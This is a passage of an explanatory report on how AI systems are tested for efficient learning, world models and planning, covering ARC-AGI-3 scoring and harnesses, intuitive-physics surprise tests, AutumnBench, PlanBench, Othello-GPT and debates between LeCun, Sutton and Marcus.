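Chollet argues that a system with unlimited prior knowledge or experience can become highly skilled at any number of tasks with little or no ability to generalise. A fair test therefore has to control the knowledge and experience each system has. BabyLM limits training text, and Atari 100k limits play. Chollet's own benchmarks instead use tasks intended to be new to everyone and to require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

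### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 are the coloured-grid puzzles that the small recursive networks attempted. In a simple made-up puzzle, the first grid has a tall grey bar on the left and a short one on the right. In the grid paired with it, the tall bar is red and the short one is blue. The colours could depend on height or position. In the next pair, the tall bar is on the right and again turns red, so height is the better explanation. The solver then colours the bars in a new grid.

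Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle set in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that take several steps to apply. People need about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. The best language models now solve most of the puzzles in both sets. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

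### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle comes with all the information needed to solve it, whereas an animal or a robot often has to explore to find what it needs. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests this kind of exploration with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do, which object it controls and how to win. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

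Every move counts towards the score, including those made just to see what happens. Reasoning between moves is free. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in ARC Prize's official scorer:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median number among first-time human players who completed the level. An unfinished level scores 0. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

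Suppose an agent plays a six-level game as follows:

| Level | Human actions (h) | Agent's actions (a) | (h/a)² | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | unfinished | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.71 and the weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 36.7% for the game. Even with perfect play on the first five levels, it couldn't have scored more than 15/21, or 71%. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, which would be 300 on level 6.

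On level 3, a person might spend 10 moves learning how things work and 20 moves finishing. An agent that explores for 40 moves and then also finishes in 20 needs 60 in total and scores 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the formula penalises unguided exploration quadratically but does not count computation. It therefore favours agents that think for a long time before each move.

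A system can score 30% by finishing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as the human baseline, so the score is not the percentage of games solved.

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. In the data on the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another, bp35. The private games are harder. The human baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed to complete it. An online critic, momom2, calls this "basically p-hacking", arguing that the rules guarantee a high human score and punish anything below it. That charge seems too strong, since ARC Prize publishes the rules and the public data. But a score of 100% represents a typical successful player, and a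 typical person would score well below that.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no leading language model reached 1%. Under the present rules, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* originally reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. ARC Prize later changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15, which increased scores slightly.

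By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a different harness, it scored 99.9%.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. Here, it gives the model the current screen, passes the model's move to the game and determines what information from earlier turns the model receives. One frame contains 4,096 cells, so the full record of a long game soon exceeds a model's input limit. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

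ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best results, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points to more than 80. Both columns use the same network, so Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly all the games, but with the Standard harness it apparently lost track of much of what it had worked out. People playing these games remember their earlier reasoning without special arrangements, which is a good argument for taking the higher figure seriously. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence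 should manage with its own notes. ARC Prize now reports both results.

A harness can also contain strategies for the games themselves, which makes the score much less meaningful. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the rest. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in bp35 the score was 0% with or without it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thinks harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits but general settings available to every customer are fair. The Provider Adapter seems to meet this standard.

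GPT-5.6 Sol also improved when OpenAI turned on preserved reasoning and condensed histories, scoring 38.3% compared with its official 7.8%. That is almost five times the official score, but OpenAI's account is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison for mixing two harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the improvement from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large.

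With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. So a system built on a language model can now learn some unfamiliar games with less interaction than a typical successful person. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, not counting bonuses.

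For an earlier contest in summer 2025, ARC Prize released a preview with three public games and three hidden ones. Unlike the later language models, the winner, StochasticGoose, was a small convolutional network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% by searching widely for a winning combination. The language models played different games, so the scores are not directly comparable.

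Researchers disagree about why weaker models fail. ARC Prize concluded from the Duke experiment that seeing the grid wasn't the limiting factor, because the same model could succeed with the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper from November, argues that perception matters more than planning. If it is right, part of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 may come from reading grids better rather than from learning rules or planning more efficiently.

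### Showing a model the impossible

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can learn invented rules. To test knowledge of ordinary physics, researchers have adapted a method from infant psychology. Infants can't explain what they expect, so psychologists show them a possible event and an impossible one, and measure how long they look at each. In one version, a ball rolls behind a screen and either reappears or vanishes. If infants look longer when the ball vanishes, they probably expected it to still exist.

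For a world model, prediction error takes the place of looking time:

surprise = distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of what actually happened

Suppose the model's errors at three moments are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 when the ball reappears, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 when it vanishes. The average error is 0.23 for the possible video and 0.43 for the impossible one, so the model gets this pair right. Random guessing would be right half the time. The test requires no labels, language or special training.

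*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests of V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys dataset, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. A pixel predictor and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. However, the language models had a different task, which was to compare two videos and say which was impossible. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now several generations old.

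A breakdown by type of event shows more clearly what V-JEPA had learned. These results are for a smaller version trained on instructional videos:

| Event type and test set | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Objects persist when hidden (IntPhys) | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects persist when hidden (InfLevel-lab) | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity (GRASP) | 74.9% | 55.3% |
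| Inertia (GRASP) | 62.0% | 54.3% |

V-JEPA showed no significant advantage over untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. It was much better at detecting that an object had vanished than that one had passed through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may need to act on objects to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, similarly suggests that visual data may not be enough.

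The absolute scores are probably too high, because Garrido and colleagues chose, for each property, the length of preceding video that gave the best result. They did this for all the models, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

Garrido and colleagues also trained V-JEPA on only 128 hours of unique video, and it was still right on over 70% of IntPhys pairs for every property tested. A baby awake for 4,000 hours a year sees that much in about 12 days. They take this as evidence that a learner doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects. But training still took a great deal of computation, because the model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video regardless of the dataset's size, which meant going through those 128 hours about 2,000 times.

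V-JEPA also matched or beat people recruited online on the private IntPhys test. In 2025, Florian Bordes, Quentin Garrido and others introduced IntPhys 2, a harder successor with more complex scenes. They found that most models scored close to 50% on it, while people were almost always right. V-JEPA therefore seems to match people only on simple scenes.

Maes and colleagues gave LeWorldModel a simpler surprise test in three simulated environments. They either moved an object instantly to a random place or abruptly changed its colour. Surprise rose significantly after the move in all three environments, but not after the colour change. They conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

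This is weak evidence that LeWorldModel understands physics. A predictor that always predicted no change between frames would also make a large error when a block jumped across the table. The test does show that embeddings follow an object's position. It is also unclear why a model should be insensitive to the colour change, since real blocks don't suddenly turn from blue to red. GRASP counts failure to detect such a change as a mistake. In the *stable-worldmodel* experiments, changing a colour before the task began ruined LeWorldModel's planning, so the model is not completely insensitive to colour.

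### Exploring first and answering later

In a surprise test, the model only watches. In ARC-AGI-3, it acts, but a player could win without understanding much beyond the route to the goal. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate learning from testing. Their AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds. The player explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. It then has to do one of three tasks:

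- **Fill in a missing part.** The player sees a recording with some areas covered and chooses the correct final picture from six.
- **Detect a change.** One of the world's rules changes partway through, and the player has to say when. A late answer gets partial credit and an early one gets none.
- **Reach a target.** The player has to produce a given pattern in part of the grid.

Suppose rain makes plants grow in one world. A player who understands this can work out how tall a covered plant should be, notice when rain stops having an effect, and water the right squares to produce a pattern. A policy trained only to grow the tallest plant might fail all three tasks.

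Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored higher than the models in every world and every type of task. Resets and waiting to see what happened each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7% of each model's actions. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as someone would to check whether an effect was real. The models did this less, and they tended to keep applying a rule after identifying evidence against it.

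However, Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile result of the 20 people who attempted each problem as the human score, rather than the average, partly to leave out people who made little effort. If only five of the 20 solved a pass-or-fail problem, the human score for it was 100%. Comparing this score with a single attempt by each model exaggerates the gap, though probably not enough to explain it across all 43 worlds. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. No model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and given the progress since then, today's models might do much better on AutumnBench too.

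AutumnBench measures how good a world model the player ends up with, but it doesn't penalise longer exploration, so a slow learner could score as well as a quick one. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, but it tests only whether the player can win, not how good its world model is.

### Contamination, shortcuts and unequal starts

Test material can leak into training data. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the benchmark's own colour codes, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them or named the benchmark. The model's training data evidently included ARC material, though not necessarily the answers, since the test puzzles were private.

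A developer can also train a model on a huge number of imitation puzzles without seeing any of the test puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. But the general format has been public since the 2025 preview, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after that. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gain to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

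Models can find shortcuts even when no test material has leaked. Untrained networks got 58% on one GRASP task, where guessing would get 50%, so the possible and impossible videos must differ in ways that have nothing to do with physics. ARC Prize looks for shortcuts in its games by having programs press keys at random for up to a million steps, and aims for levels that random play solves less than once in 10,000 tries. This makes lucky wins unlikely, but a player can still be good at this kind of game and little else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of Chollet's whole approach. ARC Prize says Astra's result doesn't make it a general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals.

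People and machines also start with different knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 contains no words, numbers or familiar pictures, which removes some of the advantages that Dubey and colleagues found in human players, but people still have a lifetime of seeing objects move and experience with other video games. Astra starts with knowledge from a huge amount of text and code, and can write itself precise notes, while ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad. In AutumnBench, people saw a moving picture in real time, while the models read lists of colour names with no time limit. Differences in score may partly reflect how easy the material was to take in.

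The largest omission from ARC-AGI-3's scoring is pretraining. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes everything a system experienced before the test, but the ARC-AGI-3 score covers only what happens from the first move. A model that had practised on a million similar games could therefore get the same score as one that had practised on none. Outsiders can't correct for that practice unless developers disclose it.

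## Can language models already learn quickly and plan?

GPT-6 Astra, which runs on a language model, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. This result challenges researchers who have argued for years that language models can't learn new tasks efficiently or plan. Their objections differ, though, and recent results are much stronger evidence against some than against others.

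### What the critics object to

LeCun thinks text captures only a little of the world. People write down little of what they learn from handling things, such as how firmly to hold a wet glass. In his Brown lecture, he asked why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table. He accepts that predicting the next item works very well for text, but says it fails for noisy, continuous data such as video. He also says that agents built on language models go directly from a situation to an action and can't predict the action's effects.

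Richard Sutton, who designed the Dyna maze agent, objects that language models learn from text instead of from their own experience. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. An agent that learns from experience tries something, sees the result and corrects its prediction, while a network trained on text has only a record of what other people did. Sutton argues that such a network has no goal in the world and therefore no standard for telling a good action from a bad one. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, because they won't run out of data.

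The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is mainly concerned with reliability. Since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he has argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples because they don't represent rules that hold in every case. For example, a network may add short numbers correctly but fail on longer ones, whereas someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length. Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit rules.

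### A 1% chance of error

LeCun also has a mathematical argument. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. According to the trade site PPC Land, LeCun stated the assumption that errors are independent in his slides for a New York University seminar, and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

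Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. Even if they are, the formula has an encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s when it gets each step right with probability p:

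H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, the longest feasible task, H, is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether errors are independent of one another. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy on each turn, that would have taken 69 turns. One reason for the faster decline is that earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the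 record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors, and larger models were no more resistant.

The independence assumption is therefore false, and these models did worse than the formula predicted. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by planted mistakes, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without writing out its working, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

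The assumption that a model can't correct its errors matters more. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, and after a mistake, each later token has a 10% chance of correcting it. The probability that the answer contains no uncorrected mistake then settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%, however long the answer gets. LeCun could reply that e was meant to count only fatal errors. But e would then be lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes, perhaps far lower, and nobody could use the formula to predict failure without measuring e.

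Some tokens also matter more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are always right, it succeeds about 40% of the time. The success rate still falls exponentially with length if the number of important tokens grows in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it grows more slowly, but they haven't fitted their model to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that the kind of text matters too, because a mistake in code mostly damages what is nearby, while one in a poem can spoil the whole poem. This seems to understate the damage in code, since a program may call a faulty function thousands of lines later.

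### A million moves without a mistake

Engineers can also add error correction from outside the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models working alone usually succeed with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but fail abruptly with more. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves.

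Their system treats each move as a separate problem. It asks the language model for the next move again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing the right move is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, a small increase in k makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing 20 disks without error |
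|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The system completed the whole puzzle without a mistake, and it needed only a fairly small model without special training in reasoning. Voting depends on independent errors, though, because copies that tend to make the same mistake will vote for it. Meyerson and colleagues, most of whom work at the IT company Cognizant, reduced this risk by discarding badly formatted answers, which often contain bad reasoning as well. They also divided the task into steps themselves. A short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle. The result shows that errors don't have to overwhelm a language model on a long task, but most long tasks don't come with a list of steps that the system can check by voting.

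### Learning from the prompt

Language models can learn from examples in their prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Researchers have traced a simple form of it to parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. If a story introduces a character called Orlin Voss, the model becomes more likely to follow the next "Orlin" with "Voss", even if the name never appeared in training.

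In-context learning can do much more than copy. In 2022, Shivam Garg and others trained a transformer on many sequences of inputs and outputs, each generated by a different random linear function. When they gave it examples from a new function, it predicted further outputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem. Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have carried out something like a learning procedure as it processed the prompt. But it first had to train on a huge number of similar problems.

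In reply to Sutton, Patel pointed out that a model working on a maths problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again with another. Sutton answered that language models are never really surprised, because they make no adjustment when something unexpected happens. He is right that the weights don't adjust, but behaviour can change within a conversation, as it did when Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Sutton's description fits the 2025 models in AutumnBench better, because they often kept applying a rule after seeing evidence against it.

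### Adding rewards and search

Modern language models learn through reinforcement learning as well as by imitating text. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and an automatic check finds two correct answers. Training makes the written reasoning in those two attempts more probable, and the model tries again. The check provides a standard of success that plain text doesn't. This method only works if the model sometimes succeeds, and Patel argues for starting with text because imitation makes early successes likely enough for rewards to guide further training.

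Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case. The consequences of a mathematical step follow from rules, so finding a proof resembles ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of physical actions by observing them. The distinction is reasonable, but software falls somewhere in between. When a language model runs a program it has written, the computer returns a result that the model didn't generate and may not have predicted. A developer can reward the model based on that result.

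Search at run time can improve answers further. In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, for example 12 / (3 − 5/2) from 2, 3, 5 and 12. A model that writes its answer from left to right can easily commit to a bad first step. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, has the model propose several first steps, judge which could still lead to 24, and continue only from those. It raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% to 74%, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. This is planning in much the same sense as MuZero's tree search, except that one language model proposes the steps, works out their results and evaluates them.

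### From five blocks to 477

PlanBench, which researchers at Arizona State University introduced in 2022, tests planning more formally. Each problem lists the possible actions, what each one requires, the starting state and the goal. In its best-known domain, Blocksworld, a robot hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. If C is on A and the goal is to put A on B, the model has to move C to the table before it can lift A. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the logic but replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words, so a model can't rely on what it has read about stacking blocks.

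Early language models did badly on the ordinary problems and almost completely failed on the disguised ones. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3 Flash now scores 97% to 99% on four PlanBench domains, two of them disguised. GPT-5.4 scored only 7% to 49%, with an average of 28%. But GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77%, so GPT-5.4's low scores may be due more to the settings than to its ability. Another language model graded the plans by comparing them with reference answers, which is less reliable than checking each move.

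Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a better test. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of over 1,000 moves. A program checked every move, and the models had no access to tools. In a second round, random strings replaced every name. The table compares the models with two classical planners, which are search programs that don't depend on names at all:

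| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps. If it had a 1% chance of an uncorrected error at each step, it would produce a valid plan that long about once in 35 million attempts.

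Recognising the disguised problems doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its written reasoning showed that it often identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But with random names, it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and also seven fewer in the four it never identified.

The models' planning ability is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain with repetitive plans, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where the classical planner LAMA solved 34. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch, which works but wastes moves. The test counted any valid plan, regardless of length, and classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest one. They also run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while the language models need many graphics processors.

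Language models can therefore now plan, at least when someone gives them the rules. LeCun's robot planners instead have to learn from recordings what their actions do. A high score on PlanBench is no evidence that a language model could do that.

### Board positions and orbits

A planner needs to keep track of the state of the world as it changes. The best-known evidence that language models can do this comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and others trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the rules or the state of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers found that they could use probes to read the contents of each square from its internal activations.

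A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations to match a slightly different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the predictions depended on the representation. However, the experiment covered only the task the network was trained on.

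Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such a network would use the board to learn something new. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position and trained the network further on a few examples. If the network used the board, it should give the same label to two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer that had already learned Othello did so 70% of the time, compared with 71% for one that started with random weights. The transformer that had learned Othello was also worse at telling different positions apart.

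The network seemed to group positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had some squares wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. That is enough to predict the next move, but not to answer other questions, such as who has more pieces along the edge. This is consistent with the Othello-GPT findings, since a network can represent the board well enough for one task without building on that representation when it learns another.

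The same researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A separate program searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

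*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, and the network never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own errors.

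They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's physics needs only two, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

With two positions, a probe could recover the force from the network's activations with an R² of 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² fell to about 0.9, but the network represented the shape of the whole ellipse almost perfectly. This representation was closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's explanation of them, and the network predicted distant positions more accurately than the two-position network, which represented forces.

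A network can therefore predict accurately without finding the underlying law, and accurate prediction may even favour a different description. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian version by building in an assumption they already knew to be right. Their evidence also comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the network could use forces in a new task. All of these networks are small and were trained only on moves or orbits. The results are a good reason not to infer understanding from accurate predictions, but they don't show what a large model trained on physics textbooks represents.

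### Learning that lasts

A model that learns a task from three examples in its prompt uses new data very efficiently. To make that learning permanent, a developer has to change the weights, which usually takes many more examples and can make the model worse at tasks it already does well.

This damage is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on an old task and (w − 3)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets w to 1. Training on the new task alone then moves w to 3, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 4. A large network has enough weights to learn both tasks, but ordinary training does not protect the weights that the old task depends on. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data or by storing new knowledge in a small set of extra weights, but neither method makes it routine for a model to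 learn from each day's work.

Many assistants instead save notes and put them into later prompts. The main dispute is whether this counts as learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer pointed out that assistants remember things about her and learn in context. Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." He and Javed, his former student, argue that because the world is far more complex than any agent, no amount of advance training can cover it, and an agent will always have to adapt to the part of the world it is in.

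Their argument supports adaptation after deployment, but it doesn't show that adaptation has to happen in the weights. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preferred delivery day, but should work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as hearing that a machine's bearing is wearing out. Notes also take up limited space in the prompt, and Astra's much lower scores on the Standard harness suggest that having to rely on them can make a model perform much worse. A fair test would give the same months of work to a fixed model with notes and to one that updates its weights, then compare their mistakes on new jobs.

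Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network. The main published tests of the algorithm were on a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, so his claim about forgetting is still mostly a prediction. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

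### Where language models end

Many current systems combine a language model with the alternatives that critics of language models recommend. For example, Assran and colleagues connected their V-JEPA 2 video encoder to a language model with about 8 billion parameters. A small network converts the video embeddings into the form in which the language model receives words. The combined system had the best results for its size on several video question-answering tests, although the encoder had learned without any text. This suggests that researchers don't have to choose between the two approaches, but answering questions about a video is a different task from predicting what an action will do.

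Other hybrids divide up the work of planning. In PoE-World, a language model writes the world model as a set of short programs. La Malfa and colleagues use a language model to translate a problem into a formal planning language, then pass it to a classical planner. Their method raised GPT-5.4's average on the four PlanBench domains from 28% to 97.5%, the kind of improvement Marcus would expect from adding explicit rules. It barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's average, which was already near the maximum, and didn't help either model much with scheduling meetings and trips.

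The phrase "beyond language models" therefore no longer describes well what a system can do, and it doesn't clearly describe the system's design either. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, like most language models. Dreamer 4 trains in a world model but then acts without using it, and LeCun criticizes language-model agents for something similar. A language model, however, can search through possible steps before it answers.

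Two narrower distinctions are more useful. One is whether a system learned the effects of actions from recordings of the world or mainly from what people wrote. The other is whether it chooses an action by scoring predicted states, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, or generates the action directly, with or without written reasoning first. The evidence that a system needs a separate world model for text and code is now weak. Whether robots need one is still unclear, since neither LeWAM's policy nor π0.5, which builds on a model pretrained on images and text, was reliable on a physical robot.

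## Would more efficient learning change forecasts of AI progress and risk?

Forecasts of AI progress usually depend on how much data and computing power developers will have. A system that needed less data could keep improving after the supply of text ran short. If it needed less computation, more people could afford to build it, including some whom regulators don't watch. If it learned quickly from new experience, it could gain abilities after its developer finished testing it. Few such systems exist yet, so these claims rest more on argument than on evidence, and most of the evidence comes from language models.

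### When text runs short

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers would be training models on datasets about as large as the entire public stock of human-written text. That period has begun, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, considers continued exponential growth in training data technically feasible until around 2030. It adds that experts disagree about whether a shortage of good data will force developers to change their methods.

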